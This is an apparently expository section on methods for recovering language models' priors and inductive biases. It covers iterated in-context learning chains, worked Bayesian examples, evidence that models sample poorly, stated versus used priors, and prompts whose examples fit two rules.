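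If the true difference is zero and the share is near 50%, this takes about 430 independent replies per condition for a margin of 10 points and about 1,700 for a margin of 5 points. Replies that share a wording or a set of examples aren't fully independent, so the study will need more replies, spread over many wordings and sets.

If one-sided examples change the model's answers and the other controls don't, the model has a stable default that examples can override. If none of the controls change the answers, the default is stable even when the examples favour one side. But if neutral text or a new wording is enough to change which option the model favours, the researcher should report the range of results instead of a single default.

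## Recovering a model's prior from its responses to examples

Some methods use the influence of examples to measure a model's prior, whereas researchers use controls and calibration to measure that influence and remove it. In these methods, a researcher gives the model some evidence, observes how it generalises, and infers its prior from the result.

On the Bayesian account, evidence multiplies the prior odds by some factor, so in principle dividing the final odds by that factor recovers the prior odds. This is harder with a quantity such as a man's lifespan, which has about a hundred possible values, some of which might appear only once in thousands of a model's replies.

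### A chain of predictions

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, avoided the division by turning each of a model's answers into new evidence. To find out what GPT-4 assumed about men's lifespans, they repeated three steps:

1. Tell the model a man's current age and ask what age he might reach.
2. Draw a new age at random between 1 and the model's answer.
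3. Ask the same question about a man of the new age.

In their illustration, the model predicts that a 20-year-old will reach 65. The next age drawn is 51, and the model predicts 78. The age after that is 32, and it predicts 89. The individual predictions keep moving, but after enough steps their distribution should stop changing. With h for a prediction and d for the data, each round is

h_t ~ p(h | d_(t−1)) ∝ p(d_(t−1) | h) · p(h)

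d_t ~ p(d | h_t).

The chain settles on the prior, p(h), if the model samples its answer from the posterior (its probabilities after seeing the age) and assumes that ages arise the way the researcher generates them.

Once the chain reaches the model's prior, it stays there. If a prediction follows the prior, then the prediction and the age drawn from it follow the model's joint distribution. Drawing a new prediction given that age leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the new prediction also follows the prior. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

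Psychologists used such chains on people first. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that chains of Bayesian learners converge to the learners' prior, as *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts. In an experiment published the same year, each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The chains settled on a rising straight line within one to four rounds, whatever relationship they started from.

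### A chain with two hypotheses

A small example shows how much depends on sampling. One bag holds 70% red balls and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. A model sees one ball and guesses which bag it came from. The researcher draws the next ball from the bag it guessed, and the model guesses again, which continues the chain. The model's prior is 0.8 for the mostly red bag and 0.2 for the mostly blue one.

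After a red ball, the probability of the red bag is

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90.

After a blue ball, it is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

A model that samples guesses the red bag with these probabilities. If its last guess was the red bag, it guesses red again with probability 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.63 ≈ 0.82. If its last guess was the blue bag, the probability is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.63 ≈ 0.71. The share s of red guesses stops changing when

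s = 0.82s + 0.71(1 − s),

which gives s ≈ 0.8, the prior. Chains that start from the blue bag get there quickly, with red shares of 0.71, 0.79 and 0.80 after one, two and three steps.

A second model with the same prior might always name the more likely bag. Both 0.90 and 0.63 are above one half, so it would guess red after either colour, and the chain would give 1.0 instead of 0.8. The two models assign the same probabilities and differ only in how they choose an answer from them.

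The other condition can fail too. If a sampling model assumes each bag is 90% one colour but the researcher draws from bags that are 70% one colour, the chain settles at about 0.69.

### What the chains found in GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question, at temperature 1. In the 2025 conference version, they identify the model as an April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo.

Their most quantitative test concerned cause and effect. They showed GPT-4 how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene switched on without a certain protein, and how many of 16 did with it. From its answers they estimated the strength of the protein's effect and of the background causes, then used those strengths to generate the next counts. They treated the distribution at step 12 as GPT-4's prior.

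They then collected new judgements from GPT-4, with samples of 8, 16 or 32 fragments, and tried to predict them using three different priors. A uniform prior treats all strengths as equally likely, and a "sparse and strong" prior favours a few powerful causes. Error here is the root-mean-square difference from GPT-4's judgements, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Prior from the chain |
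|---|---|---|---|
| Protein switches the gene on: error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Protein switches the gene on: correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Protein switches the gene off: error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Protein switches the gene off: correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The chain's prior predicted GPT-4's judgements best in three of the four rows, but mostly by small margins, and the paper gives no margins of error. A uniform prior predicted the judgements almost as well, so the predictions' accuracy probably came mainly from the counts in each question. These results only weakly support the claim that the chain had recovered the prior GPT-4 used.

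Zhu and Griffiths also found that GPT-4's priors resembled people's, but they compared them by eye because the human results existed only as published plots. The peaks matched for six everyday quantities, including film running times and the length of poems, although the overall shapes sometimes differed. For example, people overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, while GPT-4's predictions were more realistic.

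An informal replication, *Eliciting priors from LLMs by Gibbs Sampling* (jschrier, 2024), suggests that the results depend on the model version. It repeated the chain about how long a cake needs to bake. A slightly earlier release of GPT-4 Turbo gave results that looked consistent with the original, which had a single common peak at 30 minutes. GPT-4o's answers clustered at 30, 45 and 60 minutes, and 14 of its 100 chains did not end in a whole number. When jschrier asked GPT-4o directly, without saying how long the cake had already been in the oven, the distribution looked quite different from the chain's, even with 1,200 calls. Nobody knows GPT-4o's true prior about cakes, so the comparison can't show which distribution is closer to it.

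### When the model doesn't sample

The strangest result came from coin flips. GPT-4 was given the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in the next 100. Over the 12 steps, the predictions moved towards the extremes, until most were close to 0 or 100. Taken literally as GPT-4's prior, this U-shaped distribution implies that most coins almost always land on the same side.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. The model may just repeat the frequency it has seen, predicting 70 heads in 100 flips after seeing seven in ten. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, which uses no prior. The next ten flips might produce eight heads by chance, and the ten after that nine. A chain that reaches ten heads or none stays there, because the model then predicts only heads or only tails.

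The average number of heads stays the same from step to step, so the share of chains that end on all heads equals the starting proportion of heads. Chains that start from three heads in ten end on all heads 30% of the time, and chains that start from seven do so 70% of the time. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If they used the three equally often, a model that only copied frequencies would have produced a symmetrical U-shaped distribution.

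Their convergence check may have missed this. They estimate that the coin chains converged after one step, yet they also describe the distribution as shifting gradually. For the gene chains they used the Mann-Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. If they used it for the coins too, it could easily have missed a distribution spreading equally in both directions.

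Cui and Yu propose varying the starting value. A chain of samples should forget where it began, whereas a chain of copied frequencies should not. They tried this on six models at temperature 1, with different results for the coins:

- GPT-4o mini's results depended on the starting value and closely matched the prediction for copied frequencies.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around one half from every start.
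- Llama 3.1 70B settled towards low proportions of heads from every start.
- GPT-4o ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at the top. Gemma 2 2B showed a similar pattern in the other direction.

On life expectancy, all six models reached similar distributions from different starting points. None of them copied a man's current age as his predicted age at death, so they must have used some background knowledge. Cui and Yu conclude that the models were sampling on this task.

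That conclusion goes too far. If the result still depends on the starting point after many steps, the model isn't sampling from a posterior in the way the method needs. But a result that doesn't depend on the starting point could come from a model that never samples. The model that always names the likelier bag reaches 1.0 from either starting point. Cui and Yu accept that a deterministic process could converge in this way, and argue that this would usually indicate a prior. That may be true, but the chain can still give the wrong value for the prior.

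Zhu and Griffiths's forecasts have the same problem. They told GPT-4 what year human-level AI would arrive and asked when superhuman AI would follow. They then drew a new year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and the model's answer, and repeated these steps. The resulting chains converged on a median of 2042, which they interpret as GPT-4's prior.

But imagine a model that always adds ten years to the date in the question. If its predictions average m years after 2024, the next date for human-level AI falls m/2 years after 2024 on average, so

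m = m/2 + 10,

and m = 20. From any starting year, the chain settles on an average of 2044 and a median of about 2043, even though the model has no belief about either date beyond the gap between them. GPT-4 may not have followed such a rule, but the published median can't rule it out.

### Repeating the same question

A more direct check is to ask one question many times. After a blue ball, a model that samples should guess the red bag in about 63% of replies, while a model that always names the likelier bag should guess it every time. With only two bags, the repeated answers also give the prior without the chain. Odds of 0.63 to 0.37 are about 1.7, and dividing them by the evidence factor of 3/7 gives prior odds of about 4 to 1, or a prior probability of 0.8 for the red bag.

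Many current models seem to sample poorly when asked the same question repeatedly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they told it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A in every call. They also gave it descriptions of survey respondents and had it answer each opinion question 50 times as each respondent. For 57% of the respondent-question pairs, it gave the same answer all 50 times.

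Instruction tuning seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from the requested distribution, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance was 0.19 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for the instruction-tuned version, 0.20 and 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and 0.20 and 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models weren't reliable either, since all three failed on both uneven five-way distributions.

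Raising the temperature may not solve the problem. In some of these tasks, GPT-4o gave its top answer so much probability that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models asked to answer "1" with a given probability nearly always gave whichever answer was supposed to be more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did this at a temperature of 2.

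These experiments explicitly asked for random answers. The chains ask for predictions, and that wording may be even less suited to sampling. A good forecaster asked for a single value for how long a 51-year-old will live should give the same best estimate every time. The method therefore needs a model that answers a request for a prediction with a random draw.

### What a model states and what it uses

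Researchers could also ask a model to state its prior directly instead of inferring it. *LLM-Prior* (2025) asked a model to express its beliefs about coins as beta distributions, a family of curves for proportions. For a coin believed to be fair, the model gave Beta(5, 5), a hump centred on one half. When told nothing useful about the coin, it gave Beta(1, 1), which is flat. Neither curve resembles the U-shaped one from GPT-4's chains.

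The questions differed, however. The prompt in the coin chains describes a psychology experiment on evaluating "the bias in a coin", and this wording suggests that the coin is biased. A further question could test whether a model uses the prior it states. After eight heads in ten flips, someone with a Beta(5, 5) prior should think the most likely proportion of heads is 12/18, or about 0.67, while someone who copies the observed frequency would say 0.80.

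In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) made such a comparison on medical predictions. To get the stated prior, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo for the mean and standard deviation of the weight a simple linear model should give each piece of information about a patient. They repeated the request in 100 wordings.

To get the prior that the model used in context, they gave it invented values for the same information and asked it to make predictions as a linear model would, without any worked examples. They fitted a linear model to its predictions and read off the weights. They then compared the two sets of weights using the energy statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and has a maximum of 1:

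| Condition | Difference between stated and used priors |
|---|---|
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |

The weights the model used in context often clustered near zero, as if it weren't using its medical knowledge. Capstick and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo had this knowledge but couldn't apply it while making predictions. They consider it possible but less likely that the stated weights never reflected the model's knowledge.

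They then gave the model 25 labelled patients and checked whether its weights changed as Bayes' rule requires, given the prior it had used. The changes matched Bayes' rule well for diabetes but poorly for heart disease. For breast cancer and hypothyroidism, the predictions after the examples were too far from linear to interpret. These results add to the mixed evidence on the Bayesian account, though the model is now very old.

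The stated priors were still useful for prediction. On private data about urinary tract infections, which the language model could not have memorised, a linear model that started from the stated priors beat one that started from an uninformative prior, however many labelled examples they were given. This shows that the stated weights contain good information about patients. But for a researcher studying the language model's tendencies, the prior it uses in context is the better guide to its behaviour when that prior differs from the stated one.

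### Examples that fit two rules

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts whose examples fit two rules equally well, then tested the model on cases where the rules disagree. This method didn't need a chain or a posterior.

In one prompt, every example labelled "1" is a positive film review and every example labelled "0" is a negative restaurant review. The label could depend on sentiment or on topic. A positive restaurant review separates the two, because it should get "1" if sentiment matters and "0" if topic matters. For any rule h, the measure is

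accuracy on h = share of test cases where the model's answer agrees with h.

The two rules disagree on every test case, so their accuracies add up to 100%.

Each prompt had 16 examples, eight with each label. Si and colleagues averaged the results over three random sets of examples and used 1,200 test cases. They used contextual calibration to correct for any preference for "0" or "1". This is safe here because they wanted to measure a preference for a rule, and each rule assigns both labels equally often.

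The experiments covered two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Both showed a strong bias toward labeling reviews by sentiment rather than by features such as length or final punctuation. On comments that might be toxic, neither showed a clear bias toward labeling by toxicity or by features such as the religion mentioned.

The models differed on tasks that involve pairs of texts. When the standard task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the models followed the competing rule in this share of the test cases:

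| Competing rule | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Genre (government or telephone) | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Word overlap between the sentences | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 41.9% | 34.7% |

The base model usually relied on genre or word overlap, while the instruction-tuned model usually judged whether the sentence logically followed. The models differed in the same way on questions about a passage. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks.

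A score near 50% is hard to interpret because the model may use both rules about equally, or it may have learned neither and be guessing. Adding test cases on which the rules agree would help distinguish these possibilities, since a model that follows either rule should get nearly all of them right and a guessing model should get half. Without such cases, the result for toxic comments could reflect guessing as easily as a lack of preference between the rules.

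Si and colleagues also tried to change text-davinci-002's preferences. Replacing the labels "0" and "1" with words that named the genres raised its use of the genre rule (government or fiction) from 28.7% to 95.5%. Replacing half the examples with ones that fit only the genre rule raised it to 66.0%. The model was much harder to steer towards word overlap. Meaningful labels slightly reduced its use of the overlap rule, and examples that fit only that rule raised it from 39.2% to 51.9%.

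Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on current models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) studied a related question in models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. On the same test questions, both models were more accurate after examples that fit only one rule than after examples that fit several, and the gap generally grew with more examples. Larger models therefore still depend on how well the examples specify the task, but the comparison doesn't show which rule they prefer when several fit.

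The design would work for gambles. In every example, the chosen option could both be certain and have the higher average payout, such as $20 for certain over a 50% chance of $30. A test question would then offer $10 for certain or a 50% chance of $30. A model that chooses the $10 has generalized the examples to "avoid risk", and one that chooses the gamble has generalized them to "take the higher average".

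This method measures how the model interprets someone else's choices, which may differ from how it chooses by default. A model could assume that people who take guaranteed payments dislike risk, and still prefer the option with the higher average payoff when given no examples.

### Trying the method on a known learner

Researchers can test a method for recovering priors by applying it to a learner whose prior they already know. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, show why this test is useful. They gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 points on an unknown curve, asked for its height at a new position, and worked out which kind of curve made the models' predictions most probable. Jagged curves fit the predictions best for every model size, even when the true curve was smooth.

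They then ran the same analysis on statistical learners built with a prior for smooth curves, and it again indicated a prior for jagged ones. A prior for jagged curves allows a wide range of heights, so almost any prediction looks fairly probable under it. After they corrected for this, the Qwen-3 predictions fit smoother curves better in some cases. The apparent preference for jagged curves was therefore partly a product of the analysis, but a preference for curves that change over short distances remained after the correction.

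The same check would have been useful for the coin chains. Running them on a simulated learner that copies frequencies takes very little compute and immediately produces the U shape.

### When a direct question is better

A direct zero-shot question is usually the better way to measure a default tendency. A researcher who wants to know how often a model takes a guaranteed payment can count its choices without assuming anything about posteriors or sampling. Suppose a model has a prior of 0.8 on the red bag and always names the likelier bag. Before it has seen a ball, it will name the red bag every time. That result correctly describes the model's behavior, though it doesn't reveal the prior.

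To learn what a model knows about a population, it's better to ask for the whole distribution at once. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 survey questions with those of real Americans, on the same 0-to-1 distance measure. Collecting one answer for each of 100 simulated people gave an average distance of 0.46, while a single request for the percentages gave 0.22. They warn that nobody can check such a description in advance for a population without survey data. The description is also of other people, so it shouldn't replace a measurement of the model's own choices.

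Chains are more useful when a model won't answer the direct question, or when its assumptions show only in how it handles evidence. GPT-4 often declined to predict specific dates, so Zhu and Griffiths used a chain for their forecasts. Researchers who use a chain should first repeat a few of the questions about 50 times each, because if the model gives the same answer almost every time, the chain's final distribution comes mostly from the researchers' own random draws.
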